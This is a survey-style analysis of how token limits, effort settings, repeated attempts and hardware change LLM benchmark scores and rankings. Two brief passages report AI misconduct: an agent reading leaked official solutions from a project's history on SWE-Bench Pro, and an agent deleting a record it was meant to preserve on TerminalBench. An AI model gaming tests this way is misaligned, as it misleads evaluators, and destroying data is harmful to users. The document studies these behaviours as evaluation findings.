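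| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | not significant |
| GPQA | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | not significant |
| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | p < 0.05 |
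| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | p < 0.01 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | not significant |

Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks, with p below 0.01 on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. But a reversal is significant only if one model is significantly ahead of another at one token limit and significantly behind it at a different one.

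On GSM8K, which model scores higher depends on the token budget. LLaMA-3.3 70B is 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B at 256 tokens but 17 points behind at 4,096, a reversal far too large to be due to chance on 1,319 questions. Qwen-3 32B's accuracy rises from less than 8% at 256 tokens to about 92% at 4,096.

MATH-500 does not show a statistically significant change in the best model as the token budget grows. LLaMA-3.3 70B leads significantly at the three smaller limits in the table, but GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 tokens has a p-value of 0.11. On GPQA, the lead at the largest limit is two questions out of 198. The smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, leads at 512 tokens and falls well behind at 1,024, but its lead has a p-value of about 0.03, which misses the claimed significance level. One such result among a dozen comparisons is not surprising.

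The GPQA scores at 512 tokens are also a poor measure of scientific ability. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, more than the top model's 21.2%. Most failures at that limit must be responses that never reached an answer.

The effect of the token limit also varied by subject. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to pick a model for each question. Giving the program the token limit as an input raised accuracy by 1.6 to 5.7 points within a single benchmark, but lowered it from 24.2% to 22.9% when the program was trained on the two mathematics benchmarks and used on GPQA. Knowing which model is best at 512 tokens in mathematics may therefore not help someone choose a model for science.

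### Cut-off answers and wrong answers

A model can fail under a token limit either because the limit cuts its answer off or because its complete answer is wrong. Raising the limit can help only with cut-off answers.

In this study, the token limit should have affected answers only by cutting them off. The prompts never mentioned the limit, so the models could not adapt to it. The models also ran at temperature 0, which means they always picked the most likely next token. Each model should therefore have produced the same text for a given question at every limit, up to the cut-off. LLaMA-3.3 70B's lead at 256 tokens thus shows mainly that it reaches its answers in fewer tokens.

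Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 pairs of runs in which a model finished with the right answer under a smaller limit and a wrong one under a larger limit. They call this overthinking, but the answer cannot change if the text is the same. A more likely explanation is that cloud services do not always return identical text, even at temperature 0. LLaMA-3 8B, which the study ran through three cloud providers, accounts for 712 of the pairs.

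To separate the two kinds of failure, they compared the models on questions that all four had finished. They report the winners only at 4,096 tokens, so the results can't show whether the best model changes with the limit, but do show how much cut-offs can matter. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B leads with 71% when cut-off answers count as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B leads with 87% on the questions that all four finished. On GPQA, even the largest limit cut off 60% of Qwen's answers and only 0.5% of LLaMA-3.3 70B's. Leaving out the cut-off questions also biases the comparison, because the questions a model finishes tend to be easier.

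Whether a cut-off answer should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If an app's budget allows only 500 tokens per answer, a model that needs 2,000 is no use there, and a test for that app should count cut-off answers as wrong. The test prompt should state the limit, as the app's developer would, because the model may then shorten its reasoning to fit. A test of what a model can do should raise the limit until cut-offs are rare.

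### Budgets of millions of tokens

A limit of 4,096 tokens is tiny for current models, which can use millions on one task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied budgets of millions of tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and ran three models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same harness, all at high reasoning effort.

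The team tested the six models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). It added earlier results from two hacking tests, one with 71 separate challenges and one that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The hacking tests covered some of the same models and some others, bringing the total to 12 models.

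Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the hacking challenges and 100 million on the simulated attack. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the harness reported after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

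McFadyen and colleagues calculate a scaling curve from these runs. If run i reaches its best score s(i) after k(i) tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

S(i, t) = s(i) if t is at least k(i), and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of S(i, t) over all runs. Like the best-so-far curve of a search method, it can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. These curves therefore cannot show whether extra reasoning makes answers worse. In runs without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks when the team counted only the first or only the last submission.

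The next table shows how much the six models gained, on average, when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the largest budget tested. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
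| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench seem to have risen little mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. The rate of 9.2 points is rough, since the team had to estimate the usual budget from a time limit, but all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, which makes the gain less than a problem and a half.

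Extra tokens raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were almost the same with and without feedback.

### A growing gap or a reversal?

McFadyen and colleagues mostly describe cases where a larger token budget widens the gap between two models without changing which is ahead, as would happen if one rose from 30% to 50% and the other from 20% to 25%. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. The newer models did better mainly because they solved tasks the older ones could not and succeeded more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on most benchmarks, though not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

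The figures that McFadyen and colleagues report imply that some models' curves cross, though they do not discuss this. On FrontierMath, Kendall's tau between release date and success at the largest budget is 0.87. Six models make 15 pairs, so the newer model was ahead in 14 pairs and the older in one. Tau between release date and the budget at which a model first exceeds 5% success is −0.33 on the same benchmark, so the older model passed 5% at a smaller budget in five pairs. In at least four of those five, therefore, the older model was ahead at some small budget and behind at the largest.

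The same calculation gives at least three crossings on TerminalBench and two on Humanity's Last Exam. These crossings may not matter much in practice, because the older model's known lead is at a budget where it had only just passed 5% success. On FrontierMath, each model made 120 runs, so 5% is six successful runs, and luck could easily decide which model reached 5% first. A test with a small budget would usually have understated the newer models' lead, and would less often have put the wrong model ahead.

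### The same effort label, different budgets

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning effort instead of a token limit. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 161 practical tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data from several services. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three runs.

| Effort | GPT-5.4, tasks solved | GPT-5.4, output tokens per run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro, output tokens per run |
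|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 2,381 | 32.3% | 1,659 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 3,631 | 34.2% | 2,014 |
| High | 60.2% | 5,518 | 55.9% | 4,342 |

GPT-5.4 led at every setting, although its lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Even at low effort, it solved slightly more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at high effort, using about half as many tokens.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank among the other models is less certain because it depends on the effort setting. At their highest settings, Gemini 3 Flash solved 48.4% of the tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 42.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats both at high effort but would lose to both at medium or low. A leaderboard that ran it at a default of "medium" could therefore rank it several places too low.

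Setting every model to the same effort level does not give them the same token budget. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a study of how well models identify the meaning of a word in context, accepts comparisons only between models at the same effort level. But in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47 reasoning tokens per tool call at high effort, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 236 at low effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash also used about as many at medium effort as at high.

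### Reversals between current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 recent models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four similar questions. The main score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure.

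| | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, score | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, score | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, average reasoning tokens | 14 | 204 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, average reasoning tokens | 787 | 9,852 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 12.5 points below Google's Gemini 4 Neon at low effort and 6.6 points above it at the highest effort. Assuming the scores are independent, the published confidence intervals imply p-values of about 0.006 for the first gap and 0.07 for the second, so Neon's lead is unlikely to be chance, but Astra's is less certain. Comparing the models question by question could give a more precise test.

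The winner also depends on how one matches the budgets. Neon wins if both models run at "low". Token use is most similar when Astra runs at its highest setting and Neon at its lowest. In that comparison, Astra scores 92.4% and Neon 86.8%, and Astra uses about a quarter as many tokens. This ratio is approximate because, as Kelly and colleagues warn, companies count tokens differently.

Astra gained most on mathematical and symbolic tasks, where its score rose from 57.2% to 98.3%. Neon already scored 95.8% on these tasks at low effort. Astra was ahead at both settings on questions about pictures, so the ranking does not reverse for someone who needs a model to read images.

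A newer model can score lower than its predecessor at low effort but higher at high effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.9% and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3%. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra led by 92.4% to 83.4%. The low-effort gap is small enough to be chance. It may also come from a change in the "low" setting, because the older model used 65 reasoning tokens at that setting and the newer one used 14.

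The largest reversal comes from switching reasoning on. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four benchmarks at several effort settings. One benchmark has 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and each model tried every problem ten times. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.3%. At low effort, Sol led by the same 24 points, scoring 96.7% to Sonnet's 72.3%. A model with reasoning off can still work through a problem in its visible answer, which may explain Sonnet's high score with reasoning off. On graduate-level science questions, the two models scored almost the same with reasoning off.

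Another reversal disappeared when the team corrected the test. On 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Sol beat the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna by 27 tasks to 17 at low effort, but Luna led by 37 to 34 at extra-high effort. The task files included the project's history, where an agent could find the official solution. Sol looked at it in 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the team removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol led by 26 to 25 at extra-high effort. Each model tried each task only once, so neither result at extra-high effort shows which model is better. The correction does show that a model with a higher budget can score better by finding leaked answers.

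When one model is much stronger than another, changing the effort setting rarely changes which one scores higher. In the study of word meanings, more effort raised GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%, still far below the 95.0% that GPT-5.5 scored at its lowest setting. On *CaveBench* (2026), where models reconstruct sequences of six events, GPT-6.1 Sol was at least 45 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at every setting.

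### Why more reasoning can lower a score

Extra reasoning corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let p be a model's accuracy before the extra reasoning, f the share of its wrong answers that the reasoning fixes, and b the share of its right answers that it breaks. The new accuracy is

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose extra reasoning fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers (f) and breaks 3% of its right ones (b). A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 58.5%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 93.2% because it has few wrong answers to fix. Accuracy falls for any model that starts above f/(f + b), which is 87% here. If two models have the same f and b, the gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same. Their order can reverse only if they differ in f or b.

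Sun and colleagues counted the tasks that models gained and lost when given more effort. When a model called Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it solved 21 more and lost 5 that it had solved at low effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it gained 5 tasks and lost 8. Some of these losses are due to chance, because a model may also fail a task on a second try at the same setting. In a separate check with four runs per task, they found that losses were about as common as expected by chance.

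Other losses have a visible cause. In a TerminalBench task that required cleaning up a software project, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then made it worse in later submissions.

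Longer reasoning also may not help if the model has misread a picture. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in their test to errors in visual perception. On the picture questions, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 62.1% at low effort and 47.9% at the highest effort, while its mathematics score rose from 85.5% to 93.3%. There were only 51 groups of picture questions, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra reasoning helped.

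A model that reasons for longer can also run out of tokens before it finishes its answer. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, this happened to Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, which spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on a single turn. Raising the output limit did not help, because the reasoning expanded to fill it. At medium effort, the same model beat both of its rivals running at high effort. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium effort and 24.4 at high. Qwen has a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) than the other models, and it was the only model to fill its window, which happened in 65 runs.

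The largest drop was on *CaveBench*, where Gemini 3.8 Flash got 20.5% of the sequences right on its first attempt at medium effort and 6.0% at high effort. The cause is unclear. Longer reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the reasoning grew by only 9%, from about 5,300 tokens to 5,800.

A user who can check answers can change the effort level between attempts. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first answer failed a check. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. Part of the advantage comes from having a second attempt, which the models at fixed effort did not get. The method saved money for only some models. Counting only API charges, it cost 17% less for GPT-5.6 Sol but 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

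## Does it matter how a budget is divided among attempts?

A budget of a million tokens allows one long attempt at a task or ten shorter ones, and the choice can change which of two models scores higher. Extra attempts don't help a model that solves the same tasks every time, but they can help a lot when a model solves many tasks occasionally and someone can tell which of its answers is right.

### Pass@k

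The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task is correct, averaged over all tasks. Making exactly k attempts per task would give a noisy estimate, so testers usually make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 1 attempt in 10 is correct, half of all possible sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%.

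The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 41% in this case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this formula underestimates on average. Using it amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be counted several times.

Suppose model A always solves half of a test's tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. B's pass@k is 1 − 0.8^k.

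| Attempts per task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

A leads with up to three attempts, and B leads with four or more. A would be far ahead on a leaderboard that reports only pass@1 but far behind on one that reports pass@10.

### Recognising a correct answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts gives a correct answer. Someone who runs B four times still has to work out which answer is correct. If they pick one of the four at random, they are right 20% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If they pick the most common answer and B's wrong answers are all different, they are right 28% of the time, still far below A's 50%. If B tends to repeat the same wrong answer, picking the most common answer may do worse than a single attempt.

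Extra attempts help less when the checker is imperfect. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. With up to four attempts, B's success rate is 52%, compared with 59% with a perfect checker. With up to ten, it is 69%, compared with 89%. More attempts can't raise it above 71%, because two in seven accepted answers are wrong.

Search methods don't have this problem because they score every candidate, which is why restarts work in optimisation. Software tests and formal proofs can check a language model's answers in a similar way, but there is often no such check for medical advice or a legal opinion. For these tasks, pass@k can still show what a model can produce, but it overstates how useful the model would be.

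### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare one attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. The scores in the table are averages over the six models at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Total token limit | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
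| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten attempts help only if each is long enough to make useful progress on the task. On HealthBench, about 2,300 tokens per attempt are enough for a reply to a patient. A FrontierMath problem may take hours of calculation and testing, and ten attempts don't outperform a single attempt until each has nearly a million tokens.

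The two arrangements had the same token limit but probably used different numbers of tokens. The harness ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and almost every HealthBench run ended this way. A single run could therefore stop with most of its 10 million tokens unused, while ten runs could each use some of theirs. Part of the advantage of ten attempts may come from this rule. A harness that prompted a stuck model to start over within the same run might get some of the same benefit.

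The HealthBench gain is also uncertain because a language model graded the replies, and its scores were noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often. But ten attempts count as a success if any one of them scores above a threshold, so one mistakenly high grade can produce a success, while a mistakenly low one often changes nothing. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more certain because the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers when the team checked it against two stronger models.

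On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into ten attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one on FrontierMath, though it had only 12 problems, so a single problem could account for such a difference. Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten attempts on TerminalBench. A test that always divides its budget into short runs may therefore understate the newest models' abilities most.

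How a budget is divided affects how to interpret RE-Bench, a 2024 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

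But the agents and the experts used their time differently. METR divided the agents' time into several shorter runs and kept the best result. An expert worked on a task for up to eight hours, and only the 32-hour figure combined several attempts. The agents' results at long time budgets therefore show what they could achieve by starting over repeatedly, rather than by working continuously for a full day. This was a sensible way to use the agents of 2024, but the results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it would suit newer ones less well. Their study had no human participants, so it can't show whether experts would still outperform agents at longer time budgets.

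### Can a base model overtake its trained version?

The number of attempts is central to a dispute about what training adds to a model. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and often train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). In the form of RL discussed here, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers.

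*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

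Training had, in effect, turned a model like B into one more like A. The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its correct solutions more often but does not teach it new ways to reason.

One objection is that a base model may reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared one base model with its trained version and had another language model judge each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the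 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Luck probably explains only part of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample checked by hand. The base models also overtook their trained versions on programming tasks, where a lucky guess would almost never pass all the tests.

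### Cut-off answers and lost problems

Two curves can also cross by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, accepted a crossing only if the trained model's early lead and its later deficit were both statistically significant. Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for having run several tests. Four of the nine were among the main examples of Yue and colleagues.

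The token limit affected the results as much as chance did. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a small RL-trained model, and its base model on the same 1,000 problems, with up to 64 attempts and three token limits.

| Limit per answer | Base model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Do the curves cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Yes, but not significantly |
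| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, significantly |

The base model writes longer answers, so a tight token limit makes it lose more correct ones. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this loss hid the crossing.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between 11 and about 60 attempts. The other two, with 7 billion parameters, showed no significant loss at up to 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of another small model. All four fell behind at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The original finding therefore holds for some models but isn't a general rule.

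Where the base model overtakes the trained one, a few problems account for the difference. Before training, one of the small models solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2% to 3% of problems the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The base model rarely solved these problems in a single attempt either, so the loss barely lowers pass@1, but with hundreds of attempts only the base model solves them.

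*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. The effect also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a method that gave the model a teacher's help on problems at or beyond its limit raised pass@256 above the base model's.

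Even with one attempt, the gain from RL training can depend on the token budget. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the models they started from, which already wrote out long reasoning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, about 82% of the change in score came from how often a model finished its answer within the limit. Yang then selected problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained models scored 68% at that limit and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

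When the starting models had enough tokens, the gain came mostly from getting the answer right more reliably. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang reran the models or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind, and confirmed only five. But a model was counted as unable to solve a problem if it failed all eight attempts, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen with hundreds.

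Almost all of these comparisons give both models the same number of attempts rather than the same number of tokens. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), training shortened a model's answers by 25%, so the trained model could make four attempts with the tokens it previously needed for three. Comparing the models at equal tokens would therefore move the crossing to a somewhat larger budget. The extra attempts would not help on problems where a trained model always gives the same wrong answer.

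### Searching for programs

Repeated sampling now also competes with more elaborate search methods. In evolutionary program search, a language model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the best programs go back into the prompt for the model to improve. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new algorithms this way. Repeated sampling is simpler because the model writes each program from scratch, and only the best one is kept.

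Researchers often don't compare their systems with a random search on the same budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared this way.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on two problems and tied on two. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs, good or bad, beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied on two. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many attempts in parallel.

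ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck could explain some of these results. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how strong the simple methods are. It reports that they did worse than the evolutionary systems on the three types of problem it tested, and that repeatedly asking for changes to the best program so far beat both.

Gideoni and colleagues found that how a researcher sets up the problem can matter more than the search method. On one problem, all the methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the team restated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, they all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

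Evolution tends to look better when researchers count model calls or programs instead of money. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), each method could propose 64 programs for dividing up a mobile network's capacity. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new proposal usually costs more.

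*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so the same number of tokens can produce nearly six times as many samples as proposals. The table shows the best evolutionary score divided by the best sampling score, as a range over the three methods.

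| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Data transfer between clouds | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling for language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how the budget is counted, but their figures suggest that the counting method has a smaller effect. When the methods produced equal numbers of programs, evolution's lead was small on four of the five tasks. Counting tokens instead lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and the one reversal, at 0.99, was within the margin of error.

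Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference. One evolutionary method had appeared to beat sampling fivefold on transaction scheduling, but the evaluator had accepted its best program even though it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Excluding such programs reduced the lead to 2%. A larger search is more likely to find flaws in the evaluator, so a score that rises with the budget may partly reflect those flaws.

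A small ratio can still matter. In the circle-packing task, which is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, the best known sum is about 2.636. A 4% lead separates a method that matches this record from one that reaches about 2.53. The comparison also stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks and evolution was still improving, so larger budgets would probably have favoured evolution.

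An evolutionary search can also divide its budget between the number of separate runs and the length of each. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolution or Illusion?* with the same three methods. On the data-transfer task, a method called EvoX came last when each method had one run of 200 steps, and first when each had 40 such runs and kept the best result. Most papers report one to three runs.

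The best division also differed between methods. With a budget of about 800 programs for a task on scheduling for language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. Scores on that task were nearly identical, so the division made little practical difference. But where the division does affect the score, using the same one for every method can favour whichever method it suits.

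## How much do hardware and time limits change AI agent scores?

The same model in the same harness can get different scores on different computers. In one experiment, looser limits on memory and processor use raised an agent's score by 6 points. Time limits can have larger effects, and in another experiment a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses that ran the same model. Neither experiment shows that models change rank when they all get the same machine and the same time, but in a third study one model led at short time limits and another at long ones.

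### How hardware affects a score

An agent depends on two sets of computers. The model generates text on its provider's servers. The agent's commands run in a container, a closed-off part of another machine, with its own files and limits.

Suppose an agent has 30 minutes for a task that requires writing 60,000 tokens and running commands for ten minutes. If the server generates 100 tokens per second, the agent finishes in 20 minutes. At 40 tokens per second, it would need 35 minutes, so it runs out of time. A queue at a busy server or a slow download of a software package can have the same effect. Without a time limit, these delays would only make the test take longer.

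Exceeding a memory limit can end a run immediately, however much time is left. A limit on processor cores slows the agent's commands, so it matters mainly when time is short.

Faster servers for model calls help some models more than others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, measured how agents spend their time. Under shortened time limits, typical runs of two GPT models spent 93% to 99% of their time on model calls, compared with 32% to 73% for two Claude models. Most of the remaining time went to waiting for commands to finish. If the servers became twice as fast, a run that spends 96% of its time on model calls would get through the same work 1.9 times as fast, while a run that spends 50% would be only 1.3 times as fast. A faster machine for running commands would help the Claude models more.

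Researchers can adjust the running times of conventional search methods for hardware differences by using a speed rating for each machine. This is rarely possible for AI agents, because an outside tester does not know which servers handled the requests or how busy they were. Anthropic has noticed that its agents' scores vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but it has not measured the effect.

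### Failures of the test setup

A run can fail because the agent made a mistake or because the test setup broke, for example when the container crashes or the model's provider rejects a request. Memory failures are harder to classify, since the limit may be too low or the agent may use more memory than it needs.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, offer a way to tell whether a failure comes from the agent's approach or from the test setup. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and released the result as version 2.1. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it until a known correct solution could run reliably, usually with at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. If the known solution has more memory than it needs and the agent still runs out, the agent's approach is a more likely cause than the setup.

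Faults in the setup can lower a score considerably. Buchanan and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Z.ai that repairing the containers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fault was a missing system tool, which crashed the harness.

Raising a limit does not always help much, though. Three of the 28 repaired tasks had only their time or memory limits changed, and the share of successful runs rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on one, from 15.0% to 18.3% on another and from 8.3% to 10.0% on the third. Gains were far larger on tasks whose tests had been rejecting correct solutions.

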